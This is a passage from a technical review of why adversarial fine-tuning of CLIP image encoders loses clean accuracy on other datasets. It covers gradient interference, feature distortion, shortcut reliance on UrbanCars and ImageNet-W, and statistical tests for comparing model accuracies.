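Let L_A(θ) be the loss on dataset A for a model with weights θ. Its gradient, g_A, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step on A moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, to θ − ηg_A, where η is the learning rate.

For any small change s in the weights, the loss on dataset B changes by about g_B · s, which is the change in each weight times the slope of B's loss for that weight, added up. Since s is −ηg_A here,

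L_B(θ − ηg_A) − L_B(θ) ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

Suppose a model has only two weights and η is 0.1. If A's gradient is (3, 1), the step changes the weights by −0.3 and −0.1.

| Dataset | Gradient | Dot product with A's gradient | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (tuning data) | (3, 1) | 9 + 1 = 10 | −1.0 |
| B | (2, 1) | 6 + 1 = 7 | −0.7 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −3 + 1 = −2 | +0.2 |

Results on B improve even though the step did not use B, because lowering either weight reduces the loss on B. Results on C get worse, because lowering the first weight adds 0.3 to the loss and lowering the second removes only 0.1.

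In adversarial fine-tuning, g_A comes from perturbed images. Clean ImageNet images don't contribute to it, just as images from B and C don't, so clean accuracy can fall even on the dataset used for tuning.

The rule also applies when a defence may change only some of the weights. If the first weight in the example is frozen, the step changes only the second, and the loss falls by 0.1 on all three datasets. Results on C no longer get worse, but A gains only a tenth as much as before.

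*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses this rule to estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a given test example, by adding up the effects of all the steps that used it. The rule is an approximation that leaves out a term that grows with η². *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) applies it to language models and shows that a small enough learning rate guarantees the right sign whenever the dot product isn't zero. With larger steps the sign can be wrong. If B's loss curves upwards by an amount k in every direction, the curvature adds 0.05k to the loss after the step above, which outweighs the gain of 0.7 once k exceeds 14. At a learning rate of 0.01, k would have to exceed 140.

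Optimisers such as AdamW don't step exactly along the negative gradient, so the calculation has to use the step they actually take. A higher loss also lowers accuracy only if the model's top-ranked class changes. The rule explains how tuning on ImageNet can lower accuracy on aircraft pictures, but predicting the drop requires computing gradients on those pictures.

### How much of the loss comes from ordinary fine-tuning?

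Researchers can separate the effect of the defence from that of fine-tuning in general by fine-tuning a second copy of CLIP on the same pictures without perturbing them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with Tiny-ImageNet and the defence TeCoA in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. Average clean accuracy over 16 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, was 59.98% for the original CLIP, 54.76% after fine-tuning on clean pictures and 46.99% after TeCoA. Ordinary fine-tuning thus accounts for 5.2 of the 13 points lost.

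*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (2024) contains a closely matched comparison, with the same loss for clean and perturbed Tiny-ImageNet pictures. Combining Zhang and colleagues' results with the scores Xing and colleagues measured for the original CLIP allows a third comparison, on the full ImageNet. All three comparisons use the ViT-B/32 encoder.

The table gives average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets that all these papers tested and that don't come from ImageNet. It leaves out PCAM because Xing and colleagues did not test it. Two of Wang and colleagues' PCAM scores also repeat their scores for cars, probably by mistake.

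| Experiment | Tuning data | Original CLIP | Tuned on clean pictures | Tuned on perturbed pictures | Share of the loss from ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 60.6 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 42% |
| *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* | Tiny-ImageNet | 66.3 | 53.7 | 41.4 | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ImageNet | 65.6 | 63.9 | 54.3 | 16% |

The perturbations add a fairly similar loss in all three experiments, between 8 and 12 points. The loss from ordinary fine-tuning varies much more, from under 2 points on ImageNet to almost 13 on Tiny-ImageNet. So much of the loss in the many papers that tune on Tiny-ImageNet has little to do with adversarial training, and better tuning data could probably avoid it.

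The Tiny-ImageNet experiment with the larger losses on other benchmarks also used twice the learning rate of the other experiment. Its clean tuning raised accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet by 21.8 points, compared with 2.6 points in the other.

These shares are rough, because the perturbed run starts from the original CLIP, not from the clean-tuned model, and the two runs may change CLIP in quite different ways. The split also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the damage comes from the perturbations, which led to losses of 16 to 22 points in the three experiments. Clean tuning lost at most 3.5 points there and in one experiment gained 3.1. On Stanford Cars, clean tuning did more harm than the perturbations in all three experiments.

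Wang and colleagues' scores for single datasets are less reliable than their averages. In their tests, the original CLIP gets only 32.4% on Caltech-101, while other papers report over 85%. All their clean scores on Oxford Pets are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that they tested on a few hundred pictures instead of the full 3,669.

Tuning on clean images gave almost no protection. In the text-guided attention paper, the model tuned on clean images averaged 0.25% accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255, while the model tuned on perturbed images averaged 28.28%. The protection therefore comes from the perturbations, although much of the loss on other benchmarks may have a different cause.

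Wang and colleagues attribute both kinds of loss to overfitting. They measured how far the weights moved from the original CLIP weights, and found that adversarial fine-tuning moved them further than clean tuning did. The model whose weights moved further also lost more accuracy, but this is a correlation across only two training runs. Distance can't be the whole cause, because by the gradient rule a step of the same length may help one dataset and harm another.

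### Features that stop fitting together

A classifier has two parts: an encoder that turns a picture into features, and a final layer, the head, that turns features into an answer. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue that fine-tuning causes feature distortion: it changes the features of pictures like the tuning data and adjusts the head to match. The features of other pictures change less, so the adjusted head no longer suits them.

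For example, suppose the correct answer for an input (x₁, x₂) is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced a good feature, x₁ + x₂, and the head only has to multiply it by 2. But in the tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

- If training may change only the head, the head goes from its starting value of 1 to 2. The model then computes 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is right for every input.
- If training may change everything, it raises the head and the weight on x₁ together, since both reduce the error equally fast. They stop at about 1.41 each, because 1.41 × 1.41 is 2. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, as no tuning example gives any reason to change it. The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is perfect on the tuning data and wrong elsewhere.

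Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for models with a linear encoder and a linear head. The encoder's gradient is zero in every direction that the tuning data don't cover, so tuning doesn't change the features there. If the pretrained features are perfect and the head starts at random, the model has some error outside the tuning data throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. The model can be right in the uncovered directions only if the head gets close to the ideal one. But the encoder changes along with the head, so by the time the head is that close, the features in the covered directions have changed too, and the model is wrong there instead.

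They then compared the two kinds of training on real networks, including a CLIP model with the ViT-B/16 encoder, tuned on ordinary ImageNet pictures:

| What training may change | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 79.7 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Everything | 81.7 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 |

Compared with training only the head, fine-tuning the whole model is more accurate on ImageNet and its near-copy, ImageNetV2, but 6 to 18 points less accurate on drawings, artworks and difficult photographs. Over ten such tests with several pretrained models, accuracy averaged 66.2% for training the head alone and 59.3% for full fine-tuning.

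The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from an intervention. If distortion happens because the head starts out wrong, fitting the head first and then training the whole model should prevent most of it. Kumar and colleagues tried this, and average accuracy on the ten tests rose to 68.9%, while accuracy on the tuning datasets was slightly higher than with full fine-tuning alone. On a test with 17 kinds of animal, the features moved less than a tenth as far as they did under full fine-tuning. Even when full fine-tuning was stopped at the point that gave the best accuracy on the other datasets, it reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the head alone under the same rule.

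The results also supported two of the theory's conditions. With weaker pretrained features, full fine-tuning did better than tuning the head alone on new kinds of animal (71% against 66%). It also did better when the new pictures closely resembled the tuning data.

A direct measurement of the features gives weaker support. In the animal test, full fine-tuning moved the features of pictures of the kind used for tuning by 0.0188 on average, and those of the other pictures by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the other pictures' features should have stayed nearly still and instead moved 89% as far. Real pictures of different animals share most of their shapes and textures, so training on one kind affects the other.

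Distortion can't explain every loss either. When OpenAI fitted a classifier to CLIP's vectors, accuracy rose 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell slightly on average across seven other test sets, including losses of 3.8 points on ObjectNet and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. The encoder was frozen, so the features hadn't changed, and the losses must have come from how the new classifier used them. It may have relied on cues that predict the label only in ImageNet.

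The theory also hasn't been tested on defences like TeCoA. Kumar and colleagues used no attacks, and CLIP's head is the set of text vectors for the classes, which are good from the start and stay fixed. Fine-tuning with such a head still lowered accuracy on other datasets in all three clean controls, so a bad starting head is at most part of the reason. The theory's account of uneven change in the features probably does apply, since the text vectors for dishes or cars can't adjust to a changed encoder.

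### A fixed list of class names

Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's large losses on clean images from other datasets to training with a fixed list of class texts, which can badly distort how images relate to any text outside the list. Hufe and colleagues use the same reasoning when they suggest that Defense-Prefix learned features specific to ImageNet-100.

TeCoA's loss can even reward a model for discarding information. For example, suppose vectors have three coordinates. The text "dog" is (1, 0, 0), the text "mouse" is (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate records an image's setting, such as a kitchen or a street. A picture of a dog has the vector (0.6, 0.2, 0.5). Its cosine is 0.74 with "dog" and 0.25 with "mouse", a lead of about 0.50. If training sets the third coordinate to zero, the vector gets shorter and the cosines rise to 0.95 and 0.32, a lead of 0.63. An attacker must then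 overcome a wider gap, so the loss falls, but the vector no longer distinguishes a kitchen from a street.

Tuning on fewer classes can leave more of the image vector unconstrained. ViT-B/32's image vectors have 512 coordinates, and the texts for Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes can cover at most 200 independent directions. The loss does nothing to preserve information in the remaining 312 or more. ImageNet's 1,000 texts could in principle cover all 512. This may be one reason tuning on Tiny-ImageNet does more damage than tuning on ImageNet.

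FARE is a partial test of the effect of class names, because it uses none. It usually keeps more clean accuracy on other datasets than TeCoA, but it also keeps each vector close to the original one, which alone could explain the advantage. On satellite images, removing the class names didn't help at all.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the list of class names matters less than how training uses it. They kept TeCoA's loss and all 200 Tiny-ImageNet names, and added a penalty for departing from the original CLIP's probabilities for those names. Average clean accuracy rose from 46.99% to 58.28%, which is higher than after ordinary fine-tuning and within two points of the original CLIP's accuracy. A label such as "dog" gives only the correct name, while the original probabilities also reflect how much the picture resembles each of the other 199 classes. Training the model to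 keep this information apparently preserves much of its ability to classify images from other datasets.

Xing and colleagues removed the fixed list by tuning on web pictures with their captions. But perturbations computed from captions distort the image vectors and can damage the encoder during training, so the team added penalties for departing from the original model. They found that keeping the vectors close to the original ones markedly improved clean accuracy.

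Wang and colleagues found no benefit from preserving features instead of probabilities. Their disagreement with Xing and colleagues may come partly from vector length. In Wang's tests, the version that penalised any difference between feature vectors averaged 38.3% accuracy on clean pictures, but one that compared only their directions reached 53.0%. Xing and colleagues also used vectors scaled to the same length.

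### Changes in the deeper layers

The explanations so far treat the encoder as a single unit. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated which of the encoder's layers provide the protection and which cause the losses. Starting from the input, they replaced the parts of the original CLIP one after another with the corresponding parts of a model fine-tuned by FARE or TeCoA, and measured accuracy after each replacement.

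The original CLIP scored 0% on attacked pictures from Caltech-256. Using FARE's weights for only the embedding layer, which turns patches of the picture into vectors, raised this to 55.0%. Also using FARE's weights for the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers contributed little.

Accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures of flowers, food and cars fell as the replacement reached the middle and deep layers. Nie and colleagues conclude that these layers, which combine details into recognisable objects, had become too specialised to ImageNet.

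FARE's embedding layer suppresses fine detail, much as noise training does. Its first attention layer has almost stopped responding to the image. Its outputs for a plain white image and for 500 random images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

Swapping layers is a kind of intervention, since each stage changes only which weights are replaced. But it can't show what would have happened if training had left the deep layers alone, because FARE's early and deep layers were trained together. Nie and colleagues describe the changes in the deep layers as correlated with the loss of accuracy.

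They therefore built a defence, R-Adapt, that freezes all of CLIP's weights and imitates only the two early changes:

1. A filter slightly blurs the picture before it enters the encoder.
2. The output h of the first attention layer is replaced by αA + βh, where A, the "anchor", is the same for every picture.

The anchor can be the first attention layer's output for a plain white image, taken from either the original CLIP or a fine-tuned model. In the versions with an anchor from TeCoA or FARE, β is zero, so the layer's output no longer depends on the input image. Alternatively, training can adjust the anchor on 2,000 attacked ImageNet images, with α at 0.8 and β at 0.2. The table shows averages over 16 datasets, including ImageNet.

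| Model | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from the original CLIP | 66.2 | 48.4 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from TeCoA | 65.5 | 53.8 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 55.6 |
| R-Adapt, trained anchor | 67.0 | 57.2 |

All four versions keep far more clean accuracy than the fine-tuned models. This supports the view that changes to the pretrained weights cause most of the loss, but it doesn't show that changes to the deep layers in particular are responsible, because R-Adapt freezes the early weights as well.

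Freezing the network doesn't prevent every loss either. With the trained anchor, accuracy falls from 90.8% to 81.5% on food and from 54.8% to 45.6% on satellite images. The deep layers keep the original CLIP weights, so these losses must start at the input filter or the first attention layer. In a separate test of the two components, the filter alone lowered accuracy on food by 5 points and the anchor alone by nearly 7.

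The scores under attack are hard to believe. Nie and colleagues report that FARE loses an average of only 3.4 points under perturbations of 4/255, whereas in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests it lost an average of nearly 29 points at the same strength. The two averages cover different datasets, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Nie and colleagues also report that the blur filter alone raises accuracy on attacked Caltech-256 pictures from 0% to 57.5%. An attacker who knows about a fixed blur can include it when computing the perturbation, so the blur should offer little protection.

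Results like these would be expected if the perturbations had been computed against the undefended model and then tested on the other models. The clean scores don't depend on the attack, but the claim that robustness comes mainly from the first layers is based on the same kind of attack, so it needs to be tested again with perturbations computed separately for each model.

A more direct test of the deep-layer explanation would be to fine-tune two copies of CLIP under the same attack, updating only the early layers in one and only the deep layers in the other. If Nie and colleagues are right, the copy with updated early layers should gain most of the protection, and the copy with updated deep layers should show most of the losses on other datasets.

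## Can a defence make a model rely more on misleading cues?

Tuning can damage features that other datasets need. A defence can also lower accuracy by making a model rely more on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but not in general. For example, a model that recognises ships partly by the water around them does well on ships at sea but badly on a ship in dry dock. Adversarial training increases reliance on shortcuts under some conditions, and methods that reduce reliance on one shortcut often increase reliance on another.

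### Why resisting an attack can favour a shortcut

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y as a weighted sum of features x. The core features determine y, apart from a little noise. The spurious features, which serve as shortcuts, correlate with the core features but do not affect y. With enough data, ordinary training gives the spurious features a weight of zero.

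Adversarial training minimises the error under the worst permitted attack. If an attacker may change the features by a total size of ε, a model with weights θ has a worst-case error of

|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ measures the size of the weights in a way that depends on the attacker's limit.

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and both always equal y in training. Then the weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, and (0.5, 0.5), which use both, each predict y perfectly.

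| Attacker's limit | Size of the weights | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: total change | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2: root of the summed squares | Root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞: largest single change | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

With ε = 0.2, an ℓ2 attacker can shift the prediction by 0.2 if the model uses only the core feature, but by 0.14 if it uses both, because the attacker must divide the budget between them. Training against ℓ2 attacks therefore favours the weights (0.5, 0.5). If the spurious feature changes sign at test time, this model predicts 0.5y − 0.5y, which is zero, while the core-only model is still right.

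An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full 0.2, so using both gives no protection. But if the spurious feature is larger, say 3y, a weight of 1/3 on it predicts y perfectly, and the attacker can shift the prediction by only 0.07. Training against ℓ∞ attacks then favours a model that ignores the core feature, and if the spurious feature changes sign, that model predicts −y.

The example explains the preference but doesn't show that adversarial training changes anything, since ordinary gradient descent from zero weights would also end at (0.5, 0.5). Moayeri and colleagues avoid this problem because their spurious features predict y less well than the core ones. For normally distributed features, they proved that the average loss under attack is

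0.36σ² + (0.80σ + ε‖θ‖)²

where σ² is the mean squared error without an attack and the two constants are rounded. Smaller core weights reduce ‖θ‖ but leave an error, which the correlated spurious features can partly make up.

In a simulation with two core and three spurious features, the spurious share of the squared weights rose with ε under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it stayed near zero until the spurious features were made larger. When the correlations changed at test time, models that used all the features lost more accuracy than models restricted to the core ones. The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which suits an object and its background better than an object and its colour.

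### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether image classifiers behave in the same way, using 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten were trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks, at five attack strengths and in two network sizes.

One test used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. The "background gap" is the accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus the accuracy with backgrounds from random classes. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models had a larger gap than the standard model, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models did. The ResNet-50 with the strongest ℓ2 training lost 18.9% of its correct answers with random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

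Results were similar on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds in which 95% of the training pictures have the matching background. The researchers trained a new last layer on each frozen network and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. The gap was larger than the standard model's in all ten ℓ2 models and in six of the ten ℓ∞ models. Models that differ only in attack strength aren't independent evidence. But the gaps on both datasets grew almost steadily with attack strength, which supports a real effect for ℓ2 training. The ℓ∞ counts, five or six out of ten, are close to what chance would give.

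A third comparison is harder to interpret. Relative to their ImageNet accuracy, the adversarially trained models did about as well as standard ones on ImageNet-C but worse on ObjectNet, where the backgrounds are unusual. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does harm only when a shortcut stops working. But ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, which changes how the object itself looks. They also left weather effects such as fog out of their ImageNet-C test, and Yin and colleagues had measured some of the largest losses from adversarial training on those effects.

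Relying on a shortcut can make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures red or green according to their class and trained ordinary models on them. On test pictures with the same tints, accuracy under attack was higher when the tint matched the class more reliably. The tint raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much as it raised accuracy on clean pictures. High accuracy under attack may therefore come partly from a cue that the test set shares with the training set but other datasets don't contain.

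Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible reason for the mixed ℓ∞ results. They analysed a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, and varied how easily each feature separates the classes. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when that feature matched the label only moderately often. When it matched the label very often, the training reduced reliance on it only if the core feature separated the classes more easily, and could otherwise increase that reliance. Their experiments used only artificial data with two features, and they note that separability is hard to measure in real images.

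TeCoA and FARE train against ℓ∞ attacks, so neither paper establishes whether its defence makes CLIP rely more on backgrounds. Greater reliance on backgrounds could explain both defences' large losses on ObjectNet, but so could distorted features.

### UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts

Waterbirds has a single shortcut, so a method that removes it may appear to solve the whole problem. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset built with two shortcuts. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickups and vans. Each picture shows a car pasted onto an urban or country background, with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

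In the 8,000 training pictures, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 pictures. The test set has equal numbers of each combination.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50, averaged over six runs. "Usual accuracy" weights the test groups as in training. The other columns show how far accuracy falls below that figure when a cue doesn't match the car.

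| Method | Usual accuracy | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| EIIL, guided by a one-epoch model | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, guided by a two-epoch model | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
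| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

GroupDRO puts more weight on whichever labelled group the model currently handles worst. With labels for only one shortcut, it nearly removes the accuracy drop from that shortcut but at least doubles the drop from the other. With labels for both, it reduces both drops but lowers usual accuracy by 6 points.

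EIIL needs no shortcut labels because it infers groups from the behaviour of a briefly trained model, so its result depends on what that model has learned. After one epoch (one pass over the data), the standard model's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of pictures and with the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, they agreed with each in about 71%. So EIIL suppresses mainly the background when it uses the one-epoch model and mainly the object when it uses the two-epoch model. With the one-epoch model, accuracy on pictures with the wrong object falls from 86.4% to 70.8%, so the wider gap reflects a real loss in accuracy.

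CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another. It is meant to improve accuracy in general, not to remove shortcuts, and it nearly triples the drop for backgrounds. The largest increase, to 60.2 points, came from a method that discards pictures until every combination of car and object is equally common. That leaves only about 800 of the 8,000 training pictures, which may explain part of the increase.

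### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. The researchers made ImageNet-W by writing "shortcut" three times in semi-transparent Chinese characters across the middle of every validation picture.

On these pictures, a standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which is strong evidence that it had learned to connect watermarks with cartons. But the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points while overall accuracy fell by 26.7, so many errors must have had another cause, perhaps characters that hid part of the object. The fall also depended heavily on the choice of characters, and was only 6.1 points when the watermark was "one two three four five six"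 in Chinese.

CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, which had no training on ImageNet, lost 4.4 points on ImageNet-W. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, or six of the 50 carton pictures, but the average probability it assigned to "carton" hardly changed.

The researchers then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with extra training pictures designed to remove one shortcut at a time. In the table, the carton column shows how much a watermark raises accuracy on cartons, and the texture column shows how much accuracy falls on pictures redrawn in artistic styles. A value closer to zero is better in every column.

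| Extra training pictures | Watermark | Cartons | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Random watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Artistic styles | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| New backgrounds | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Li and colleagues point out that artistic styles preserve the outline of a watermark or make it clearer, and that new backgrounds leave it in place because it lies over the object. This plausibly explains the higher carton scores, but the difference between +30 and +36 is only three pictures. The other increases are half a point or less. ImageNet is therefore much weaker evidence than UrbanCars that removing one shortcut strengthens another.

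### Last Layer Ensemble

Training a single classifier on all these altered pictures works less well because the alterations can conflict. Li and colleagues propose a method that keeps them apart:

1. For each known shortcut, a program makes copies of the training pictures in which that cue no longer matches the label.
2. On top of one shared encoder, a separate last layer learns from each kind of copy, and another learns from the originals.
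3. An additional layer learns to recognise which kind of alteration a picture has.
4. At test time, the model combines the answers of the last layers, weighted by how likely each alteration seems.

On UrbanCars, this reduces the accuracy drop when both cues are wrong from 69.2 to 5.9 points and lowers usual accuracy by 0.9 points. The weighting in step 4 matters. When the researchers simply averaged the last layers on ImageNet, the loss from watermarks was 17.8 points instead of 6.2.

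The method's main limitation is that someone has to know every shortcut in advance and have a way to alter it. The UrbanCars experiments used exact outlines of the cars and objects, which ordinary photographs lack. The method's name is also slightly misleading, since the UrbanCars results depend on retraining the encoder too. With a frozen encoder, the drop with both cues wrong was still 43.3 points. On ImageNet, the method reduced the fall on artistic styles by only 8 points, to 61.

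They also extended an automatic method to look for two unknown shortcuts instead of one. Both drops on UrbanCars were slightly larger than under standard training.

### How removing a shortcut can cost accuracy

A shortcut sometimes supports the right answer against another misleading cue, so removing the shortcut also removes that support. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proved when this happens in a linear model. Each cue in the model adds to the right class's score if it matches that class and subtracts the same amount if it doesn't.

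Suppose a bird counts for 1, the background for 2 and a watermark for 2. The model is right when the total is positive.

| Picture | Uses every cue | Ignores the background | Ignores both shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
| Both mislead | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |

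Ignoring the background turns a right answer into a wrong one when only the watermark misleads. But the lowest total rises from −3 to −1, and Alavi proved that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group. The UrbanCars results mostly agree. GroupDRO and EIIL each made one drop larger, but accuracy when both cues mislead improved every time. CutMix is an exception, though it doesn't remove a shortcut in the theorem's sense.

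The effect also appeared in an experiment with bird photographs that combined a background shortcut with a watermark. Training a ResNet-50 with random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Training with random watermarks lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, to 85.8% with random watermarks, and to 98.2% with both.

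The same reasoning applies to defences against misleading text. If a jar is correctly labelled, a defence that makes the model ignore text removes evidence for the right answer.

### Newer models

The pattern persists in CLIP, but newer encoders depend less on these shortcuts to begin with. Alavi also tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder in the bird experiment. The average changes all went in the direction the theory predicts, both with full fine-tuning and with only a linear classifier on top.

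CLIP can depend heavily on backgrounds even without training on UrbanCars. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, a paper on correcting this dependence, reported in 2025 that the ViT-B/32 model scored 79.6% with the usual cues and 36.4% with changed backgrounds. The class names may account for part of the drop, since "urban" and "country" describe scenery at least as well as they describe cars.

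Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested methods that correct CLIP's image vectors without changing the encoder, and measured accuracy on the UrbanCars group that does worst when both cues are wrong. A linear classifier on uncorrected vectors from CLIP's ViT-L/14 scored 38.7%. PRISM, which uses a language model to guess the shortcuts and then learns to remove them from the vectors, reduced this to 3.2%. With descriptions of the actual shortcuts, PRISM still scored only 17.7%.

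Mertia and colleagues attribute this to one shortcut replacing another, because the directions for background and object overlap (cosine 0.58). But PRISM also lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 32.3% when only the background was wrong, and from 65.3% to 33.1% when only the object was wrong. If the model had exchanged one shortcut for the other, one of these scores should have risen. It seems more likely that PRISM removed information about the cars, a possibility the researchers also mention.

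Their own method doesn't need a description of the shortcuts. It finds pairs of images from different classes that the encoder places unusually close together. In UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs share a background or object, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a linear transformation that pushes the paired images apart and raises accuracy on the worst group to 81.2%.

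Without correction, the same kind of classifier scored 62.9% on this group with SigLIP, another image and text model, and 80.6% with DINOv3, a recent encoder that learns from images alone. Each score comes from a single run, and the scores are consistent with a group of only 62 pictures, but the differences are large. The researchers' method improved every score for both encoders. They did not test whether removing only one shortcut strengthens the other with DINOv3.

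Training without text may also protect a model against written cues. *SwordBench* (2026) adds wrong class names to ImageNet pictures as watermarks, and proposes that DINOv2 behaves differently from CLIP and SigLIP because it never learned to use text as a hint.

Larger vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, still make errors of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of misleading cue from mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-4o and turned them into 1,364 multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. Fine-tuning on artificial examples of many different cues raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement appeared to extend to cues that weren't in the training examples.

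Alavi found the opposite in a small network that classified pictures of cats and dogs containing eight artificial shortcuts. Removing four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The difference may come from the variety of cues in training or from the much broader pretraining of vision-language models, and no experiment has separated the two. These experiments also don't include the leading vision-language models of late 2026, so we don't know whether removing one shortcut still makes them rely more on others.

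## How can a real loss be told from chance or a poor test?

Some of the losses described so far amount to a difference of only a few test images, and some of the gains under attack disappear when a different attack is used. Chance in the choice of test images is the easiest error to rule out, because the calculation often requires only the published accuracies. Chance variation in training, selective reporting and weak attacks are harder to detect.

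### Standard errors and paired tests

A test set is a sample, and another sample of similar pictures would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n pictures, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The base model's accuracy of 36.36% on Aircraft has a standard error of 0.83 points. On Food-101, which has far more test pictures, the standard error is 0.18 points. Defense-Prefix's accuracy of 71.82% on the 110 PAINT photographs has a standard error of 4.3 points.

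Two models tested on the same pictures allow a sharper comparison, called McNemar's test, which ignores every picture on which both are right or both are wrong. Let b be the number of pictures that only the first model gets right, and c the number that only the second gets right. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

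Published tables give the difference b − c but rarely the number of disagreements, b + c. That number can't exceed the two models' combined correct answers or their combined wrong answers. More disagreements make z smaller, so a difference that passes the test at the upper limit passes whatever the real number is.

Hufe and colleagues do not state how many Aircraft pictures they used, but all twelve accuracies they report for that dataset correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 3,333, the size of the official test set. That would happen by chance about twice in a million times. The base model therefore got 1,212 pictures right and Defense-Prefix got 1,098, which is 114 fewer. The number of pictures that only one of them got right is at most the sum of those counts, 2,310, so z is at least 114/√2,310, or 2.37.

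The table applies the same calculation to the rest of the comparison between Defense-Prefix, which uses a learned word vector, and Dyslexify, which switches off attention heads. The p-value is the probability that two equally good models would differ by at least this much. The Food-101 counts may be off by a picture or two because of rounding.

| Test pictures | Models compared | Correct answers | Difference | Most possible disagreements | Highest possible p-value |
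|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Base, Defense-Prefix | 1,212 and 1,098 | 114 | 2,310 | 0.02 |
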